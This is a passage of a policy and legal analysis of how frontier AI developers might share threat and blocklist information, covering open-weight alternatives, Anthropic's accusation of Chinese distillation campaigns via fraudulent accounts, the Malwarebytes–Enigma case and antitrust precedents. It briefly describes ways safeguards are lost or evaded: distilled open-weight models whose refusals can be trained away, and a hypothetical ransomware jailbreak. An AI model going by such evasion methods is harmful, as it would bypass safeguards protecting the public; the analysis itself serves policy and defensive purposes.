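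The files recorded union activities, political views, health and safety roles, and even friendships. Much of this may well have been accurate. An auditor looking for false positives could have confirmed that a worker was a union organiser and approved the entry. The injustice was that employers refused him work because of it. A low error rate therefore doesn't make a list fair if the grounds for listing people are wrong.

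Designing Buildings' *Blacklisting case statement* describes workers who didn't know they were on the list and couldn't appeal or correct an entry. Some couldn't find work for many years. In November 2013, more than four years after the raid, the ICO wrote to 1,200 of them. The Construction Index's *Information Commissioner reaches out to blacklist victims* (2013) reported that most people on the list still didn't know they were on it.

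The performers in *Dangaard* suspected a blacklist but could not find evidence of one. Most of the people on the blacklist in this case did not suspect that it existed, so a lack of complaints from AI users is weak evidence that developers aren't sharing their names.

Eight large contractors later apologised and agreed to pay compensation, according to ENR's *U.K. Contractors Agree to Compensate Long-Blacklisted Construction Workers*. Leigh Day, a law firm that represented claimants, puts the total for 771 successful claims at around £75 million in *Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies*. Payments ranged from £10,000 to £200,000 and averaged about £97,000.

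Losing access to AI models would harm most people much less than being shut out of their trade, though the difference is smaller for someone like a freelance programmer.

### What a banned user can still use

A person banned by all six members of the Frontier Model Forum in late 2026 could still use a very good model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside the Forum, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Kimi cost half as much as Opus 5.5.

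Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 4 November. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run it without an account. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of such models by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Ergo comes from Amazon, a Forum member, so even a user banned from Amazon's services could presumably get an Amazon model.

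The lag also depends on the type of work. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in computer security at six to seven months as of October. It also lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

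For most purposes, a user banned by every Forum member could still use AI, but would have to accept an older or less convenient tool. Some people would lose more. An employer may forbid staff to send data to a Chinese service, and the largest open-weight models need hardware that few individuals own, so many people would have to rent it. Three of the biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are Forum members. There is no evidence that a ban from their AI models extends to renting their computers, but it would matter a great deal if it did.

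Attackers can use the same alternatives. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If the attacker in the third example can download a model like this, his chance of finding an adequate one is 100%, however well the five developers share. Sharing can still keep him from using the members' better models, which are about half a year ahead in computer security.

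## Telling safety threats from commercial rivals: the case of distillation

Moonshot makes Kimi, a model that someone banned by every Forum member could still use. It is also one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Sharing information to stop the copying may protect American developers' lead in computer security, but it may also weaken the best supplier outside their group. These developers are judging an accusation against a competitor, and all of them gain if it is upheld.

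### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers to prompts and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now often use distillation to generate training data (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

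Much distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Academics often distil commercial models for research, and the industry largely accepts this as long as the academics aren't building a commercial competitor. Distillation becomes adversarial when it breaches another developer's terms of service at scale.

Distillation lets the student model's developer speed up or skip some of the work of training, but the student is not a copy of the teacher. The teacher's weights stay on its own developer's servers, and the student's developer still needs chips, algorithms and other data.

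### Why developers call it a security threat

The security argument is that the student model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation can't copy the classifiers that monitor a hosted model's traffic, because they are separate from the model. Just Security adds that refusal training doesn't reliably carry over to the student, and that anyone who downloads an open-weight student can cheaply train away any refusals it has.

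Meserole told Congress that distillation poses two dangers. First, foreign rivals could develop AI faster, and hackers linked to their governments could use it against the United States. Second, once a developer releases a distilled model openly, criminals of every kind can use it without safeguards.

According to Just Security, Meserole also testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap between closed and open-weight models in cyber capabilities shrank less, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. A shorter gap gives defenders less time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

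This is a good argument for worrying about powerful open-weight models, but only part of it is about distillation. A developer that trained such a model entirely on its own data would also lose control of the safeguards once people downloaded it. Amazon accepted that risk when it released Ergo. Distillation speeds up development, so the strength of the security case depends on how much sooner it brings dangerous models.

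### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | Evidence linking the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests, which led to particular researchers |
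| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Technical traces, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for about 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

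Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't inspect the underlying data. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which makes the attributions more credible and also means that AI companies or their partners were already sharing information. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

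The abilities in the table are the general skills that make a model worth paying for, not weapons. Anthropic is concerned about how they might later be used, since a model that writes good software can also help write malware. The company also warned that foreign governments could use distilled models for military purposes and surveillance.

OpenAI had made similar accusations on 12 February in a letter to a House committee on competition with China, and Google had done so the same day in a threat report. According to Toner, all three companies regarded the activity as a breach of their terms of service, and Anthropic's account was the most detailed. Reports of the same pattern from three companies are better evidence than a report from one, though all three have the same commercial interest. Just Security reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, later said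 Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3.

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, set the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Chinese state media saw the American companies' response as a sign of "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

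### Did the Forum's members work together against it?

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation. Meserole's testimony suggests much less cooperation. He testified that antitrust worries had held members back, and Just Security quotes him as saying they had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

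Meserole probably made the remark on 4 June 2026, when he testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Just Security, writing after 23 July, describes the testimony as recent. The remark is not in his opening statement as transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, so he may have made it while answering questions. In his written testimony for that hearing, he makes the same complaint more mildly, asking for clearer antitrust guidance and adding that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

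Both accounts could be true if members exchanged signs of distillation but avoided discussing a joint response. One company might tell another that a group of accounts seemed to belong to a single campaign, and each would then decide for itself whether to ban them. Toner described something similar to the Senate on 22 April. She said that AI companies shared some information about distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but that private conversations suggested their lawyers were advising them to limit this sharing. Her source for the sharing was Bloomberg, so only what she said about the lawyers is independent evidence.

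Some of the exchange may also have bypassed the Forum, which Anthropic did not mention when it described sharing indicators in February. Investigators at two of the companies could have been in direct contact even if Meserole accurately described what members discussed at the Forum.

The Forum's members benefit if Congress believes that antitrust law is holding them back, so Meserole had a reason to emphasise their caution. But he was under oath, and Bloomberg's sources described only detection, although its headline had the companies uniting "to combat" copying. Most likely, members cooperated to some extent on detecting distillation but had not agreed on how to respond to it. They also had less need for an agreement because Anthropic and OpenAI had each already closed their services to customers in China.

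### The commercial side

Anthropic itself gives commercial reasons for objecting to distillation. It complains that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them, and that it erodes the competitive advantage that American export controls are meant to preserve. Anthropic supports those controls and uses the accusation to argue for keeping them.

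Anthropic loses revenue whenever a customer switches from Claude to the cheaper Kimi. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models weaken their commercial advantage. The timing is suspicious, but sincere warnings would come at the same time, because a better Chinese model is both a stronger competitor and a greater risk.

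According to Toner, the three American companies judged the activity a breach of their terms of service because its goal was to train models that would compete directly with theirs. Whether collecting a model's answers counts as an attack therefore depends partly on what the collector plans to sell, whereas phishing can be recognised without knowing what business the phisher is in. Joint action by companies against copying by rivals is legally doubtful in any industry. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against fashion houses that had jointly boycotted shops selling copies of their designs.

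It is also unclear who counts as a competitor, because AI developers keep entering new markets. Anthropic, for example, now offers tools for financial services and insurance. A start-up that used Claude's answers to train a small model that sorts insurance claims might have been an ordinary customer one year and a competitor the next, without changing anything it did.

Researchers could also be flagged. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt from these campaigns reads like an ordinary request for help with data analysis. Anthropic became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But a university group that studies how small changes in wording affect a model's answers would also send thousands of nearly identical prompts, possibly from several students' accounts. Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably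 also flag legitimate activity.

Individual accounts may not look unusual. The campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone. The evidence is in the coordination between accounts, which a second developer would not see if it received only a list of email addresses.

Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. This is a reasonable precaution for one company, but it puts honest students and small firms under more suspicion than other customers from the start. If Anthropic wrongly flagged these students and firms and shared the flags with its competitors, they would be excluded by the companies whose models they study or build on.

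Sharing names could also harm individual employees. Anthropic traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. If it passed their names on, several American developers might still associate a researcher with DeepSeek's campaign after she had left for a university.

### The government's position and Toner's caution

The US government wants the companies to cooperate against distillation attacks. According to Just Security, the White House promised in an April 2026 memo to help the private sector "better coordinate" against them. In September, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the companies were still warning officials, and that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

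The administration doesn't trust the companies with every kind of cooperation, though. When AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down development together, it called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration also wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so its support on distillation isn't a neutral judgement.

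Toner told the Senate that the evidence for Chinese distillation was strong, but that public information didn't show how much it had helped Chinese companies. She thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, because their engineers are innovative and American companies are also exposed to hacking and insider theft. Anthropic, by contrast, maintains that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

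The sixteen million exchanges Anthropic counted show how hard the three companies tried, but not how much distillation improved their models. A better test would compare a student model trained with the teacher's answers to one trained without them, and the American developers could run that experiment on their own models. If Toner is right, even catching every distiller would delay Chinese models by less than the American developers hope, while the researchers and start-ups flagged by mistake would still suffer the full harm.

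She also warned against measures aimed only at distillation, which she saw as one kind of misuse among several. Such measures might lead a company to reassign staff who would otherwise be looking for Chinese hackers using its models. She did ask the Department of Justice to make clear that AI companies may coordinate their defences against distillation and other misuse.

### When a security company flagged its rival

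American courts have dealt with a security company that labelled a competitor's product a threat. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sell software that finds and removes malicious programs. For eight years, neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016, Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs it thought users disliked, and its software immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products.

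Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating against it for suing a Malwarebytes-affiliated review site. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's programs used deceptive tactics to scare people into thinking they needed the software. Security judgements about rivals are difficult because both kinds of explanation can be plausible, as they were here.

The first dispute was over whether Malwarebytes was immune from the suit. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects companies that block material they consider violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The trial judge read this as letting Malwarebytes block whatever it objected to, and dismissed the case. The appeal court reversed the dismissal by two votes to one. Schroeder (2019), in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, wrote for the majority that the immunity does not cover blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus".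 She reasoned that Congress had wanted to encourage better filters, and that people who install one don't expect it to block useful software in order to hurt a competitor. An earlier ruling had protected the security firm Kaspersky in a similar dispute, but Kaspersky and the company it blocked were not competitors.

Judge Rawlinson dissented because the law contains no exception for competitors. If it is too broad, she wrote, only Congress can fix it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, predicted in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* that security companies would face more legal threats and protect their customers less well. His concern was reasonable, because Enigma needed only to allege a bad motive to get past the first stage, and a maker of harmful software that also sells a security product could do the same.

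The second dispute was about the labels. Clifton (2023), writing for another divided court in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, held that a security company makes a checkable factual claim when it calls a rival's software "malicious" or a "threat", and that a false claim of this kind may count as false advertising. "Potentially unwanted" was too vague to be true or false. The dissenting judge thought all three labels were opinions and feared that security companies would now hesitate to warn anyone.

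In June 2024 the trial court, which had dismissed the case twice, let it continue. *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?* (2024) describes Enigma's allegations that hundreds of its users complained after seeing the warnings and that customers cancelled orders. None of these rulings decided whether Malwarebytes flagged its rival in bad faith or whether Enigma's programs deserved to be flagged.

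The case is an imperfect guide for AI developers. Malwarebytes acted alone and blocked software on its own customers' computers, whereas developers who share a suspect's details may affect that suspect's access to several companies at once. Section 230 may not cover such sharing. But the judges did establish that courts need not always accept a security company's word when the target is a competitor. A company that changes its definition of a threat and immediately flags a rival will have to explain the timing.

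The ruling on labels gives companies a reason to be vague. Vague words are safer for the company, so its lawyers may prefer "potential threat actor", one of the Forum's own examples, to "attacker". But a vague label gives the recipient less information and is harder for the accused to disprove. An entry that describes what an account did, and when, is more useful to both the recipient and the accused.

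### A test for sorting entries

Members can tell most safety entries from commercial ones by asking whether the conduct would be dangerous if someone who does not compete with them did it. The examples below are made up.

| Conduct | Dangerous from a non-competitor? | What a developer could share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model to write ransomware | Yes | The method, and the account's details if the evidence is strong |
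| Collecting a model's answers with stolen access keys | Yes, because the keys' owner suffers | Signs of the theft |
| Collecting detailed answers about attacking power grids, to train a model for open release | Yes | The method, and the account's details if the evidence is strong |
| Collecting answers at a university to train a small research model | No | Nothing |
| Collecting answers to train a cheaper rival, under the company's real name | No | Nothing |

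If the answer is no, the developer can still close the account or sue for breach of contract, as any company can when a customer breaks its terms, but it shouldn't ask its competitors to help.

The test also does not clear someone just for being a competitor. If an AI company's employees tried to break into Anthropic's servers, the other developers should hear about it, because the same break-in by a criminal gang would also be dangerous. Nationality doesn't decide the result either, although a bill now before Congress relies partly on it. An American start-up and a Chinese one that collect the same answers for the same purpose should get the same result unless there is evidence that they will use the answers differently.

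Deception is harder to classify as a safety threat or a commercial matter. Opening an account under a false name looks like fraud whoever does it, but Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese-owned companies, so none of them could have bought access openly. If every false name counted as a safety threat, a developer could refuse to serve any rival and then report it as a threat for getting in anyway. A better test is whether the deception harmed a third party, as stealing keys or payment details does, or only evaded the developer's own rule about whom to serve.

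The argument about missing safeguards can pass the test, because a capable model that anyone can misuse is dangerous whether a company or a charity releases it. But developers then have to apply the same standard to themselves, since an open-weight release by a Forum member can also put a model with strong coding skills into circulation without safeguards. If members would share a warning about Moonshot's release but not about an equally capable one from Amazon, something other than the danger explains the difference.

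Anthropic would have to split up its accusation before sharing it. Any requests aimed at hacking skills would belong in a shared warning, as would any accounts that ran on stolen payment details. Apart from the false accounts, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges about coding and software tools are much closer to the last row of the table. To classify those exchanges as a safety threat, Anthropic would need evidence of what the resulting model can do in an attacker's hands and how much of that ability came from Claude.

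## Checking the arrangement against competition law

Anthropic and OpenAI may each refuse to serve Moonshot, but competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, determines whether they may refuse jointly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would forbid most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

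Judges have to decide whether the companies made an agreement and what it restrains. They then either condemn it outright or weigh its effects. If they weigh its effects, they must also decide which justifications count.

The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can all bring cases, but businesses and individuals bring most of them (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A private plaintiff who wins can normally recover three times its losses, so developers still face risk even if the government is friendly to the arrangement.

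### When a shared list becomes an agreement

A company may generally choose its customers if it decides alone. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who alleges only parallel behaviour, such as five companies each banning the same customer, can't get past the first stage of a case.

The Frontier Model Forum's members have signed an agreement to share information, so they could not deny agreeing to that. A user who sued them over a joint ban would have to prove that they also agreed to refuse service to the people named in that information, though this second agreement need not be in writing.

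The U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914) is the classic example. Retail lumber dealers objected to wholesalers who sold directly to builders and other consumers. The dealers' associations collected these wholesalers' names and sent them confidentially to members. No member had promised to stop buying from a listed wholesaler, and none faced a penalty for continuing, but the Court still found a conspiracy. Given the dealers' long campaign against direct sales, it concluded that the only purpose of circulating the names was to get members to buy elsewhere, which retailers who received them would naturally do.

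As far as anyone knows, each Forum member is also free to ignore a tip, but under *Eastern States* that freedom is not a complete defence.

In *Cement Mfrs. Assn. v. U.S.* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange customers' names. The makers sold cement to contractors for particular building jobs at a fixed price, and a contractor didn't have to take all the cement he had reserved. Some contractors reserved cement for the same job from several makers and, when the market price rose, bought far more at the old price than the job needed. The makers' association collected details of these contracts and sent people to check how much cement each job required. Members also told each other which customers were late in paying.

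The Court, with three judges dissenting, saw nothing unlawful in sharing information to prevent fraud. It also found that the makers had no understanding about which customers should get credit, and that each had used the information as it saw fit.

The lumber dealers and the cement makers both circulated names without promising to act on them. The main difference is what the listed people had done. The lumber dealers listed wholesalers who competed with retailers by selling to builders, while the cement makers listed contractors who cheated by claiming cement for jobs that didn't need it. A developer that warns others about a phishing gang is in much the same position as the cement makers. A developer that circulates the names of companies training cheaper models is uncomfortably close to the lumber dealers' position, especially if those companies did nothing worse than breach its terms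 of service.

Courts allow companies to exchange information about bad customers. In Burtch v. Milberg Factors (2011), the trustee of a bankrupt clothing chain sued finance companies that had discussed the chain's creditworthiness with each other. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the trustee had not plausibly alleged that the companies agreed on what credit to give.

### What the agreement restrains

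A ban can be unjust without harming competition, which is what competition law protects. A private plaintiff who wants damages must also show an injury to "business or property". A freelance programmer who lost clients after a ban could probably show this, but someone who used a free account for personal questions would struggle to. Many of the people wrongly flagged in the worked examples would therefore have no remedy under antitrust law, even if the developers had agreed among themselves to ban them.

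A group boycott can be illegal even if its victim is unimportant to the market. In Klor's v. Broadway-Hale (1959), a small appliance shop in San Francisco alleged that manufacturers had agreed with its larger neighbour not to supply it. The defendants replied that customers could buy the same appliances from hundreds of other shops nearby. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that a group boycott isn't excusable just because its victim is a single small merchant. A start-up that several AI developers had jointly cut off would rely on this case.

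Exchanging information can itself raise competition concerns, even without a boycott. Singh notes the Department of Justice's view that an exchange can break the law without leading to explicit price-fixing. Felstead says competitors shouldn't share information such as future prices, product strategies and customer-specific data, because knowing each other's plans makes it easier for them to compete less aggressively.

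This risk is probably greatest for capabilities of concern, one of the Forum's three categories. A developer that tells its rivals that an unreleased model can find software flaws also tells them something about its next product. It could reduce the risk by describing the danger without giving the model's name, release date or price. Reports in the threats category could disclose customer-specific data, since a report that Anthropic has banned a company also reveals that the company was using Claude.

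Customers may choose a model partly because it answers questions that others refuse, so developers that agree on what to refuse stop competing on that feature. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, counts an agreed refusal to produce certain products as a kind of boycott. On that view, a binding agreement that no model will answer certain biology questions could be legally riskier than a list of suspects whom each developer investigates for itself. A test dataset that is optional for members is much safer.

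### When courts condemn a boycott outright

Some agreements are so reliably harmful that courts condemn them without studying their effects. Lawyers call these illegal *per se*, meaning "in themselves". Price-fixing is the standard example, and its participants can't defend it by proving that they charged a fair price.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which looks at their effect on competition. The plaintiff first has to show harm, usually by defining a market and showing that the defendants have power in it. The defendants then have to show that the agreement benefits competition. If they can, the plaintiff may still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, and defendants win most of them.

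Courts judge some group boycotts under one approach and some under the other. The strictest precedent is also the one whose facts most resemble distillation. In Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), dress designers wanted to stop manufacturers from copying their designs and selling the copies for less. The designers refused to supply shops that sold copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. Guild members sold more than 60% of women's garments in the higher price range. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies and ran its own tribunals to decide what counted as one.

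The Supreme Court condemned the arrangement. The designers argued that copying was wrongful in itself, but the Court held that even if it was, they were not entitled to combine against it. Their tribunals did not justify the arrangement either, because the designers had set up a private government that made rules for the industry and punished people who broke them. Likewise, AI developers could not make a joint boycott of distillers lawful simply by adding an appeals panel.

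The developers would struggle to argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to them if distillation is just copying by rivals. Their best reply would be that the copying of the fashion houses' designs involved no fraud or danger to the public. That reply is strongest where the accounts used stolen payment details, and weakest where the only offence was building a competing model.

Fair procedure was central to Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963). Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, depended on private telephone lines to firms that belonged to the Exchange. The Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines without giving Silver notice, and later refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that a joint cut-off would ordinarily be illegal per se. The Exchange's duty under federal law to police its members might have justified the cut-off if the process had been fair, but not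 when Silver had no chance to respond.

Silver offers AI developers little protection for a joint ban, even if they give notice and a hearing first. The Exchange had a legal duty to regulate, and no comparable federal law requires AI developers to police each other's customers.

Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985) limited the case further, in defendants' favor. About 100 office-supply shops bought stock together through a cooperative, which expelled one of them without a hearing. The shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the annual profits. The Supreme Court held that the missing hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal per se. The shop first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete.

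The market definition is very important in AI. If the market is "the most capable models", Forum members together supply a large part of it. If it includes every model good enough for ordinary programming, a banned customer can still use Moonshot's Kimi or many others. Moonshot's success therefore helps the American developers' legal defence, even though those developers want to slow Moonshot down. A plaintiff would probably define the market narrowly, for instance as models that can find serious security flaws, where open-weight models are furthest behind.

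Lawyers would also disagree about how broadly Northwest applies. The cooperative in that case had an obvious commercial purpose, buying in bulk, and needed some control over its membership. Developers could argue that an arrangement for exchanging warnings also needs rules. But expelling a member who leaks tips is much closer to Northwest than barring an outsider from every member's products.

### Whether safety counts as a justification

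In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from competing on price. The Society argued that clients who chose the cheapest engineer would get unsafe bridges and buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that argument. Under the rule of reason, defendants may defend an agreement by showing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

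Developers' best moral reason for sharing blocklists and threat information may not be their best legal one. Keeping criminals from attacking hospitals benefits the public at large, but a sensible lawyer would build the case on a benefit to competition, such as cutting fraud so that developers can offer powerful models to more customers at a lower price, and would collect evidence for it.

Commentators disagree about how much room the engineers' case leaves for safety arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of AI models. One thought the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing other benefits against harm to competition, and feared that accepting safety as a justification would invite many other social goals. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation,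 but warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Just Security argues that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

The panel was discussing delays, which hold back products from everyone. Threat-sharing is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the idea that competition itself is dangerous. The cement makers wanted to know whether a customer was lying and didn't ask anyone to compete less. The Court accepted fraud prevention as a good reason for sharing information, so a developer that shares evidence of fraud can rely on that decision without winning the argument about safety.

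### The European conditions for a shared register

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits anticompetitive agreements. The closest European case to a shared blocklist is Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc (2006), in which an association of bank users challenged a Spanish register that banks used to share information about borrowers, including unpaid debts. The European Court of Justice held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if it meets three conditions.

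- The market is not highly concentrated. With only a few lenders, exchanging information makes it easier to coordinate.
- Lenders can't use the register to identify which competitor supplied an entry, because this would reveal that competitor's customers and commercial position.
- Every lender can join and use the register on terms that don't discriminate.

An AI register would face three problems. First, a few developers make the most capable models, though good open-weight models weaken this objection. Second, a recipient needs to know how reliable a tip is, which is harder if the source is secret. A central body could solve this by recording the source, hiding it from members and relaying questions between the source and the recipient. Third, the Forum has only six members, so it would need a way for smaller developers to get the same warnings on fair terms. The planned pilot with outside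 companies could help.

A register that fails a condition may still be legal. A court would look at its actual effects, and the companies could seek an exemption by showing that the arrangement brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Some borrowers pay more or get no loan because of a credit register, but the Court thought this acceptable if consumers as a whole benefit.

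Developers could use that argument too, but it is little comfort to someone listed by mistake. The Court left concerns about personal data to data protection law, which a European developer could break by sharing a user's details even if it complied with competition law.

### Applying the cases to three arrangements

The table shows how American competition law would probably treat three versions of threat-sharing among the largest developers. No American court appears to have ruled on any of them.

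| Arrangement | Closest decision | Likely result | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an attack method | Cement Manufacturers | Lawful | Whether the exchange reveals product plans |
| Sharing a suspect's identifiers, with each developer deciding alone | Cement Manufacturers, or Eastern States if the suspect is a competitor | Usually lawful | Whether the decisions are really separate |
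| Agreeing to ban anyone whom one member bans | Fashion Originators' Guild | High risk | Whether a court would condemn it outright or weigh it |

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that makes models write ransomware and sends it to five other developers. Each fixes its own model, and no user loses an account. A plaintiff would struggle to show that this exchange restrains competition. The risk comes from other topics the engineers might discuss, such as when their next models will be ready. The lawful purpose of the exchange doesn't protect that part of the conversation.

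Now suppose the developer sends the email address behind the ransomware account. Each recipient checks its own logs, and three of them ban the user. If a court accepts that they decided separately, the cement case protects them. But if members ban everyone named in a tip within minutes, a plaintiff will call this pattern an unwritten agreement, and the members will reply that the tips were good and that each company had its own reasons to act quickly. Records of tips that members investigated and rejected would be very useful evidence for them.

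Asking members to report whether they banned the suspect would increase the competition law risk, because the reports would let members check that the others are cooperating, which a cartel needs to do. The sender can still retract a tip by notifying everyone who received it, without asking what they did in response.

In the third arrangement, the developers promise to honour each other's bans, so they can no longer claim to have decided separately. If the list includes competitors, a court might well condemn the arrangement outright, as in the fashion case. If it covers only confirmed criminal gangs, the outcome would be less certain. The developers would cite Northwest and ask the court to weigh the effects, adding that competition law has no reason to protect a gang's access to tools. The plaintiff would answer that the promise also binds members to honour mistaken bans, which no legitimate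 purpose requires. A court that weighs the effects could see the promise as unnecessary, since the second arrangement already lets each developer ban a gang it has checked.

### The state of official guidance

The US authorities addressed threat-sharing in ordinary cybersecurity before AI. According to Just Security, the Department of Justice and the FTC jointly stated in April 2014 that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They explained that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans, and that they would judge exchanges under the rule of reason. Later that year, the Department of Justice told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge CyberPoint's planned platform for exchanging threat data.

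That statement bound only the two agencies. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act's exemption, which Felstead reproduces, private companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat.

The Act covers only threats to information systems and the data on them, which limits its use for AI. A jailbreak could count as a method of defeating a security control, and an address used for phishing could count as an indicator. But someone who asks a model how to make a biological virus more infectious isn't attacking an information system, so the exemption probably doesn't cover a warning about that person. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, so it is doubtful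 that it applies to distillation without stolen credentials or another intrusion.

The Act expressly gives no permission for boycotts or for exchanging customer lists, so it wouldn't protect an agreement to ban users. Lawyers could also argue about when a list of suspects becomes a customer list. Ten addresses used for hacking are clearly threat indicators, but a file of every account a developer has closed would be much harder to defend. Before sharing, companies must also remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

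The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first expired on 30 September 2025. According to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), companies went six weeks without its protection that autumn, and it lapsed again from the end of January to early February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the renewal signed on 3 February applied retroactively from the original expiry. Congress later extended the Act to December.

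Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, while the Senate version omits the renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants limits on government pressure over online speech in return for a long renewal. An AI developer whose sharing depends on the Act should check that it is still in force before each new exchange and have a separate legal basis ready in case it lapses.

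Companies now have less general guidance. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which explained when they would apply the rule of reason. The guidelines also created "safety zones", in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could replace it. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading AI developers, because they are too large and too few.

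The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 but left the 2014 statement on cybersecurity in place. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) lists reasons for the withdrawal, including that the guidelines ignored decades of later court decisions and relied partly on policies the agencies had already withdrawn. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the agencies offered no replacement.

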